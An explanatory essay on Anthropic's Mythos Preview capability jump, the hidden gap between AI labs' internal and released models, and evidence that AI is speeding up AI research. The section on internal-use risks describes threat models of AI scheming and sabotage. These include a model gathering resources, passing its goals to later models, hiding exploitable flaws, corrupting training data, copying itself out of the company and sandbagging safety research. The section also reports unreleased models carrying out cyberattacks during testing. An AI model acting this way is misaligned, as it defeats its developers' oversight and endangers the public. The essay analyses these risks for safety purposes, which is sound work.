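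Some readers were nevertheless disappointed by the 3 hours, because the same blog had used the AECI to predict 5.5 hours. abstatisticalconsulting points out that METR tested a version from February or March, while the AECI score belongs to the version Anthropic announced in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a substantial difference between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The prediction was also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, falling from 5.5 hours to 4.6 when Anthropic recalculated its AECI scores with fewer of them in May.

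Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the key advances behind the jump without significant help from the AI models of the time. If so, the next large step depends on when people have another idea of that quality. If AI had made those advances, a stronger model might produce the next one sooner.

Outsiders can't verify this account, because Anthropic considers the details of the research too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more information. Anthropic's other arguments are about what Mythos Preview could do once it existed, not how much earlier models had helped to build it. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic calculated would less than double the pace of overall progress. Todd considers the earlier models separately and concludes that Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries didn't raise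 productivity enough to explain the jump.

### Catching up, a larger run or a faster trend

Epoch AI never published a score for Mythos Preview. Todd cites outside estimates that convert the model's AECI score to about 161 on Epoch's scale, or perhaps slightly less. That is close to the industry trend, which some people took as evidence that nothing unusual had happened.

A score near the industry trend can still be a large step for one company. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, so a score of 161 for Mythos Preview would be a gain of about six points, as much as OpenAI gained with o1. The trend line was at 157.1 when Opus 4.6 came out and at 159.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Of the six points, about 2.2 brought Anthropic up to where the line had been, 2.4 kept pace with its rise, and 1.5 took Anthropic above it. Those 1.5 points equal about 40 days of industry progress, but the conversion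 is rough enough that they may not be a real gain over the trend.

A reader commenting on Todd's article noted that the converted score and Anthropic's chart come from the same AECI data. The conversion only compares the result with the whole industry instead of with Anthropic's own past, so it can't show that Anthropic exaggerated the jump. The choice of benchmarks may matter too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions using software tools. A model could therefore improve a lot on one index and less on the other.

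Catching up, as Meta had done, would explain most of the six points. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI, getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

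The public scores show a change of roughly that kind. Anthropic's best ECI rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic already had the method in February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gained 7.5 points with it. The explanation therefore only works if the company was slow to use the method on a large scale.

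Another possibility is that Anthropic trained a much bigger model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company can't easily repeat such an increase every few months, so progress would return to its earlier pace afterwards. But price is only a rough guide to size, since Anthropic later charged less for Fable 5.2 than for the weaker Fable 5.1.

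Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was back on the company's old trend on the AECI, and only one point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale. This is evidence against a sudden general speedup at Anthropic, and fits better with a one-off gain from an unusually large run, which a smaller model wouldn't share. But Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before it could apply whatever it had learned from Mythos Preview.

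In the spring, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up, and an unusually large run, but didn't rule out a lasting acceleration. One test was whether the next models were also above the trend.

### What the later models showed

The first of these results favoured a one-off jump. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's ability, but METR judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement".

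Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on the ECI, half a point above the industry trend. If Mythos Preview was at 161, Anthropic gained only 1.5 points in two months, while the trend line rose by 2.4. A company whose rate of progress had permanently doubled or quadrupled should have gained far more.

Opus 5, released in July, weakened the idea that size alone explained the jump. Anthropic's system card gives it an AECI of 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5, which is well within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had both been on Anthropic's old trend, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model to rise above it. Within about three and a half months, Anthropic had brought much of the gain to another class of model. It may have applied the same research, or used the larger model to help train the new one. Either would suggest that the gain came from more than a single expensive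 run.

Opus 5 scored 161.6 on Epoch AI's scale, about two points below the industry trend line for its release date. It was still clearly above Anthropic's own earlier trend, as one would expect from a company that had mostly caught up with the industry.

Anthropic drew a firmer conclusion in the Mythos 5.1 system card, judging that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that moved the trend line up without making it steeper. It calculated AECI scores of 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. This was thin evidence, because each score had an interval of nine to eleven points and the three scores spanned only 2.5 points, so a moderate acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

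In the same system card, METR reported that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a limited version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought this was consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI research, but also that Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on two tests that needed more judgement and open-ended reasoning.

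Fable 5.2 was then strong evidence against the view that Anthropic had only been catching up. It was six points above the industry trend in November, and a company can't get that far ahead by copying its rivals. In September, METR (2026) had examined an early version of Fable 5.2's counterpart, Mythos 5.2, and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic.

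By then, METR had also estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of AECI scores and found that the data fit quite well with a sudden jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. According to dprkay, METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination.

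A jump followed by a faster trend probably fits the evidence so far best. Catching up explains why Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic but a small one for the industry, but it can't explain Fable 5.2. A larger training run may have helped, though the results for Opus 5 suggest that it wasn't the whole cause. The case for faster progress depends heavily on the models from autumn 2026, including some that Anthropic hasn't released, and a few ordinary results would weaken it.

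### What a developer can see during training

Outsiders learned about Mythos Preview in a single announcement, but signs during training had already suggested to Anthropic that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours testing an early version for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use the model widely.

Developers get this kind of warning from snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Suppose a new model will end up 12 points above the last one, and the developer tests a snapshot every two weeks for three months. If the model improves evenly, the developer sees six gains of two points each before customers see the full 12-point gain at release.

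Snapshots of the same model can differ noticeably even near the end of training. METR has confirmed that "Model 3 Early" in its November assessment was the early version of Mythos 5.2. dprkay compares Model 3 Early and another unreleased model with the public models that share their dates on METR's chart, and finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The early and final versions of Mythos Preview also differ noticeably. A safety test on an early snapshot may therefore underestimate the finished model.

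A developer can also forecast a model's loss before the main run begins. It trains a series of small models, fits the scaling law to their losses and extends the curve to the size of the planned run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. During the main run, the developer can use the forecast to check whether the loss is falling faster or slower than expected.

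The forecast is much less informative about what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so it can change only slightly even when one skill changes a lot. The forecast also covers only pretraining, and DeepSeek's R1 shows how much ability a developer can add afterwards.

Snapshots help only if the developer runs hard enough tests on them. Anthropic used to run a set of automated research tasks to show that its models couldn't yet speed up AI research dramatically. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer treats the set as evidence that a model is below the danger level. If every recent snapshot gets full marks on a test, the developer can't see the steps between them any better than an outsider can.

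Staff impressions can also mislead. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic made several claims that it had produced a major research result on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Short tests before use can also miss rare failures. Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review, but Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes after staff had begun using the model. With Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the company based its judgement about automated research mainly on how the models performed in its employees' daily work, evidence that is available only after a model is in use inside the company.

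## How long models stay inside the company and how large the hidden gap is

Developers used the few recent models with known dates internally for six weeks to three and a half months before outsiders could use those models or equally capable ones. At the industry's pace of 14 ECI points a year, that delay hides about two to four points of progress on average. The hidden gap on any given day can be much larger or close to zero. Reports from autumn 2026 suggest it had grown by then.

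### Known lags

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a new model usually spends weeks or months in internal use before any release. Companies rarely publish when this period began, so outsiders estimating its length have to count from whatever date is known.

| Model | Starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
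| o1 | OpenAI's "Q*" already exists, November 2023 | First release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited access for partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of the related Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | METR has tested an early version, September 2026 | General release, 9 November 2026 | At least 40 days |
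| Anthropic's Model 2 | In internal use by mid-July 2026 | No release planned | Open-ended |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Both are longer than the release lag itself, which starts when staff begin using a model for real work. GPT-4's seven months include post-training and testing. The ten months for o1 start at an even earlier stage of development, in November 2023, when OpenAI's work on reasoning first became known as Q*. What OpenAI had then was probably much weaker than the model it released the next September. The ten months show how long the company kept a new method to itself, rather than how long its staff had the finished model.

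Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with an exact date for its first internal use, which Anthropic gives as 24 February. Six weeks later, partner organisations that maintain important software got access for cybersecurity work only. The end of the model's internal period is less clear because Anthropic never released it to everyone. The 15 weeks end with the release of Fable 5, a newer model, so they measure how long the public waited for something at least as capable.

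Ordinary customers were still waiting for one skill after June. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing software that exploits a security flaw. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, while ordinary customers got Fable 5, which has safeguards against such uses. A release can therefore close the gap in most fields but leave it open in one.

The 40 days for Fable 5.2 are a minimum because the count starts on the last day of September. Both METR and Anthropic's staff may have had the early version well before then.

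Six entries are too few for a reliable average, and they aren't typical. Mythos Preview has good dates because Anthropic had to explain why it was holding the model back, and routine updates probably reach customers faster. But the table may be missing the longest lags, since it can't include models that are still secret.

### From months to points

If a company releases every model after the same delay, the public always has what the staff had one lag ago. The hidden gap is whatever progress the company has made since then:

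hidden gap ≈ release lag × rate of progress

At 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag gives a gap of 7 points. If the rate of progress doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles to 14 points.

| Release lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 15 weeks | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 10 months | 11.7 | 23.3 |

A release delay of the same length now leaves a larger hidden gap than it did a few years ago, because models are improving faster. At the pace before reasoning models, 6 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay meant a gap of about 3.5 points. At the recent pace, the same delay would mean a gap of more than 8 points.

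A speedup also widens the gap before anyone outside the company can see it. Suppose a company releases models six months after its staff start using them, and its pace of progress doubles on 1 January. By 1 July its internal models have gained 14 points. The public models have gained only 7 over the same six months, because they are the ones staff used between July and December of the previous year, when progress was slower. The hidden gap has grown from 7 points to 14, while the public curve has kept rising at the old pace. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up about 1.9 times would put the company close to the right-hand column of the table.

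The formula assumes that the company's public models are as good as the best from any company. Each point they trail by shrinks the hidden gap by one point. The day before its release, for example, Meta's Muse Spark was six points behind the best model already available to the public.

### Why the true gap jumps

Progress inside a company comes in steps, so the gap opens all at once when staff get a new model and closes all at once when customers do. If each step is S points, a new model arrives every T months, and the lag is shorter than T, then the gap is S points for the length of the lag and zero for the rest of the cycle. Averaged over the cycle, that gives

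S × (lag / T)

Since S/T is the rate of progress, this is the same as the formula above.

If a company gains 7 points every six months and releases each model after three months, the gap is 7 points for three months and zero for the next three. It averages 3.5 points but is never actually that size. If the company instead made the same progress in steps of 2.3 points every two months, with the same three-month lag, it would always have at least one unreleased model, and the gap would alternate between 2.3 and 4.7 points. The average would still be 3.5 points, but the largest gap would be a third smaller.

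Mythos Preview shows how far the hidden gap can be from the average. It scored roughly 161 on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, about 8 points above Opus 4.6's 153, according to the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*. Opus 4.6 reached customers on 5 February. Nineteen days later, staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, and the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models grew from little or nothing to as much as 8 points. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 15.5 AECI points a year, a 15-week lag should produce a gap of 4.5 points.

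Against the whole industry, the gap closed sooner. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of about 161 makes a rough reconstruction possible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Best public ECI | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 156.2 | About 5 |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | About 2.5 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | None |

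By this estimate, Anthropic's hidden gap in general ability lasted about two months, until OpenAI closed it nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5. The early version in use in February was weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April, so the initial lead was probably a little under 5 points. The scores also have a margin of error of about three points either way.

Every record-setting release also gives a minimum for the gap on the day before, because the company already had the finished model and the public did not. Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points on 9 November, so Anthropic was at least five points ahead of the public on 8 November. A typical record since late 2024 implies a gap of at least about two points the day before release. These are minimums because the company may also have had a better model that it hadn't released.

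### A check against open-weight models

Nobody outside the companies can measure the hidden gap continuously, but outsiders can measure a similar one. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI has measured this gap in both months and ECI points, so its results can be used to test the conversion between the two.

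Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI estimates the delay at four months. At 14 points a year, though, four months of progress would be only 4.7 points.

Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI counts the months. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index, so a model that is probably still worse can pass. The 8-point figure has no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the delay rose to six months. Six months at 14 points a year is 7 points, which is at the lower end of the measured range.

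Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The formula converts 8 points to just under seven months, which is between that gap and the six months from the strict count. The formula seems to convert months to points accurately to within about a quarter.

An older comparison fits less well. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average delay of three months and a gap of about 7 points over a period starting in January 2023. At the rates of progress in those years, three months would account for only 1.5 to 3.5 points. The lenient way of counting months may explain much of this mismatch too, and the period includes the jump to reasoning models, when a few weeks made a difference of several points.

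The size of a lag also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale and found that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A hidden gap can also vary by skill, so a company may be months ahead in one field and barely ahead in another.

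The comparison covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. The distance from open-weight models to the most capable model in existence is the gap between open-weight models and the best public model, plus the gap between that model and the best unreleased one. In late February 2026, the total was roughly 13 points (8 plus 5), or eleven months of progress.

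### The case for a small gap

Companies tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, and competition gives them a strong reason to. An unreleased model earns no money from customers, and a rival's model may overtake it, as happened to Mythos Preview. Buck argues that OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months because no competitor was close, and that it probably couldn't wait that long now.

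Buck estimates that working at a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. At 14 points a year, 2.5 months equals 2.9 points. But this is only an indirect guide to how far ahead the companies' internal models are, because Buck was estimating the value of everything an employee learns that helps make AI safer, and thought knowledge of safety techniques mattered more than seeing new models early. Buck also already hears a lot from people at the companies, so someone outside the field would gain more from an insider's view.

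Frequent releases also limit the gap, because each update contains only a little progress. Even if staff use every update for six weeks before customers get it, the gap is usually modest.

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which disclosed two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely. The report described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), researchers were using it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without meaning to sell them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release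 stronger "Model 2"*).

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) relays that Model 2 scored 1.5 AECI points higher than Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Anthropic judged this improvement to be smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If Model 2 was the company's best model, its hidden gap in July was small.

The AECI may understate Model 2's usefulness. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal tool the broad skills that a general index measures. Oddly, the older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on this test, scoring 54.8%. But Model 2's lead of more than 12 percentage points still suggests that it was further ahead in AI research than in general ability, and an internal lead matters most in AI research.

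Model 2 also shows that the gap can close even if the company never releases the model that opened it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 soon after the August report. Its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, scored 2.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, slightly more than Model 2's lead. The margins of error are several times larger than the difference between the two leads, but customers probably had a model of roughly Model 2's general ability within a couple of months of its disclosure.

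The August report was also limited to events up to 15 July, a month before publication, so it did not cover anything that Anthropic's staff began using in late July or afterwards.

### The case for a large gap

Three reports from October and November point the other way. Two of them concern mathematics.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 mathematics problems it tried. The model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, without step-by-step human guidance. These results are strong evidence that OpenAI had a model in-house that was unusually good at mathematics, and a reader of the public charts would not have known it existed.

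The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about the size of the gap. A comparison would require giving the best public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power per answer. Reinforcement learning also works especially well in mathematics, so a company could be a year ahead there but only a month ahead in writing reports or planning a research programme.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer has checked every step of the proof. No public model had done anything comparable, and the problem is too famous for that to be because nobody had tried.

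But this was only one problem, and Alpöge, an expert, guided the approach for much of the way before the model got ahead of him. Fable 5.2 had been on sale for eleven days when Anthropic announced the proof, and nobody has shown whether Alpöge could have reached it with that model. The proof sets a minimum for what the internal model could do with expert help, but it can't be converted into ECI points.

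The broadest claim comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November that draws on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than anything the public could use, and said that recent advances had shocked researchers. The abilities they mentioned went well beyond mathematics and included science, cybersecurity and AI research. The article appeared two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2 and about a week after that of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the sources were comparing against those models, the gap had either remained after two large releases or reopened almost at once.

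A single exaggerated rumour is unlikely to be behind the story, because so many people at two rival companies agree. But the sources were anonymous, and the article gives no scores, dates or model names. "Far more powerful" could describe a lead of five points or twenty. The people most alarmed by a model are also the most likely to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not reflect the average view inside the companies. The replies Mills quotes from OpenAI and Anthropic are about safety precautions and don't show how large the lead is.

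The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Model 2's small lead dates from July, while the signs of a large gap date from October and November. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was speeding up in between, which would widen the gap even if the lag stayed the same. The measures also differ, since Model 2's 1.5-point lead is in general ability while the mathematical results cover only one field.

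The firmest recent figure for the hidden gap in general ability is at least five points just before Fable 5.2's release, or about four months of progress at the industry's pace. After the November releases, a similar gap is a reasonable guess for a company with a new model in internal use, and the accounts of Mills's sources would fit a larger one. The lead in mathematics was probably much larger, though no one has published a figure.

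The lag may soon grow. Mills reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. OpenAI had also adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Buck also expects pressure toward a longer lag, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may get so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best model to stay competitive.

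If a company stopped releasing better models, the lag would grow by a month every month, and the gap would widen at the full rate of progress. After a year, the gap would reach 14 points at the recent pace and 28 at double that pace. Other companies' releases would limit the gap only while those companies kept up.

### Why harm need not wait for release

Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but the company's own use still carries risks and can start months before release.

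*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that companies' internal use of AI could go badly wrong if nobody governs it. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and predates the current models by more than a year.

One scenario is that a company loses control of a model before any customer uses it. A company has good reason to use its best model for AI research, because skilled researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff. This work gives the model access to code, computing power and the training of later models. If the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it could use that access to gather more resources or pass its goals on to those later models, and staff might not notice. If the company also uses the model for safety research, the model could weaken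 the work meant to detect scheming.

In the other scenario, even without any scheming, a company's AI speeds up its research, which produces a better AI, and that AI speeds up the research again. The company could pull far ahead of its rivals while its public products look ordinary. Because the gap is hidden, governments and the public would have no reason to prepare and could not respond in time. The few people in charge of the company could then gain economic and political power that democratic institutions were unable to check.

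Stix and colleagues present these as threats to guard against and acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their internal models. But they expected companies to keep some advanced systems internal for their entire working lives, as happened with Model 2.

The developer's own analysis, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), has a similar focus. It considers six ways Mythos Preview might cause serious harm on its own initiative, including hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, corrupting the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company, and deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic left out pathways that depend on outside use because the model had no general release.

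Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily, including as an agent working without close human attention, so it had plenty of opportunity to take harmful actions. Anthropic says the model could perform most of the actions in question. It still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models, because evidence suggested that the model had no lasting harmful goals and that monitoring would probably catch an attempt. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk to low.

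A large step between models makes such a judgement harder, because the staff who first use a much stronger model have the least experience to go on. Anthropic was reassured partly by its experience with earlier models, none of which had shown signs of dangerous hidden goals. But it gave that record less weight than before, because Mythos Preview differed more from Opus 4.6 than previous models had from their predecessors.

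Internal use has some safety advantages. The company knows who is using the model, can record what it does, and can switch it off without upsetting customers. It can also restrict the model's permissions. Mythos Preview, for example, had no permission to manage access controls. But these precautions work only if the company keeps up with what its models are doing, and models can cause damage even during testing. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three of Anthropic's models also carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that one of them was unreleased.

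## When one developer speeds up more than the industry

Stix and colleagues warned of a loop in which a company's AI speeds up the research that produces its next AI. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much this was happening at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### How one model speeds up the next

Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one after six months of internal use. In month 0, its staff start using model A to write code, generate training data and run experiments. In month 3, they get model B, which is better than it would have been without A. They use B to help build model C, which they get in month 6, when the company releases A to customers. By then, the company has twice used one model to help build the next.

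Real models probably take longer to have an effect. Researchers need time to learn what a new model is good for, and any better method they find has to wait for a training run. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up. If so, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff got in February 2026, would have first affected the pretraining of the summer and autumn models. The scores can't confirm the delay. dprkay fitted Anthropic's data with a trend that gets faster after staff got Mythos Preview. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one when the faster trend started at once, and 1.69 times when it started ten weeks later.

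### Where the loop can stall

Some work takes the same time no matter how good the AI is. Suppose a company spends six months on each model, four on research and two on the training run. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the cycle shrinks to three months and the rate of progress doubles, assuming each model brings the same gain as before. Even if AI did the research instantly, the cycle would still take two months, so the rate of progress could at most triple.

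Computing power is another limit. Researchers with ten times as many ideas still have to test them on the same chips. AI also costs money to run. dprkay notes that daily AI spending at the 90th percentile of OpenAI's researchers doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 at list prices by mid-August. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can't double many more times before it becomes unaffordable.

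AI also helps less with work that is hard to check. A model can try a thousand versions of a program if a computer scores each one in seconds. But when the company chooses which idea gets a month of its chips, nobody knows whether the choice was right until the month is over. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

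Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for the shortage of easy ideas by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a company can't suddenly hire much faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed.

Some methods give large gains only in very large training runs, which could weaken the loop further. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company whose computing power stopped growing would stop getting these gains, so its past progress would overstate what better research alone could achieve. Davidson accepts the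 point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for their computing power to grow much.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

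### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what this would mean if it were literally true, with every employee doing everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. That is worth much more than having four times as many employees, or doing today's coding tasks in a quarter of the time. The post's formula for the speed of research is

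research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how many times faster people work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. With L at 4 and C unchanged at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But better methods produce only about two thirds of AI progress in this model. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

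By this estimate, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies progress by about 1.75, and doubling progress would take a gain of about 5.3 times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times, but Redwood Research is very sceptical of that.

The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. At 0.3, a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, while at 0.7 it makes progress more than twice as fast. Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold figure. Its own low-confidence guess was 1.55 times, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast under the same formulas.

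Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, starts from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code can replace other research work more or less easily than Kwa assumes.

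The bigger doubt is whether developers who write eight times as much code get eight times as much done. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Developers may also be using AI to write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for such problems, Kwa settles on about 2.5 times.

Putting 2.8 into the research formula gives 1.77, close to Redwood Research's 1.75, but Kwa's figure leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger runs. Including that third lowers the result to about 1.5.

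Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled. To explain this, methods would have to be improving two to three times as fast, and if people and experiments contribute equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas, an effect that Redwood Research's calculation leaves out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports deserve caution because developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

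### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

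METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR was unsure how far the result applied to messier work.

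The main public evidence is the AECI. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), from about 15 points a year to about 29. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9. METR also warned that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks had become too easy for its models.

Unreleased models helped reveal the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model had given an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, without lasting acceleration.

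METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If the same share applied to the AECI figure, AI alone would account for the rise from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes for the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those causes, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment because outsiders can't see the reasoning behind it. Among the eleven researchers METR quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. nostalgebraist objects that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. A new training method can evidently produce a change this large without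 much help from AI. METR's case therefore depends on what sustained Anthropic's faster pace in 2026, and most of the evidence on that is private.

### Why the industry figure is only 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. This is the most direct comparison so far between a speed-up at one company and the same speed-up in pooled data.

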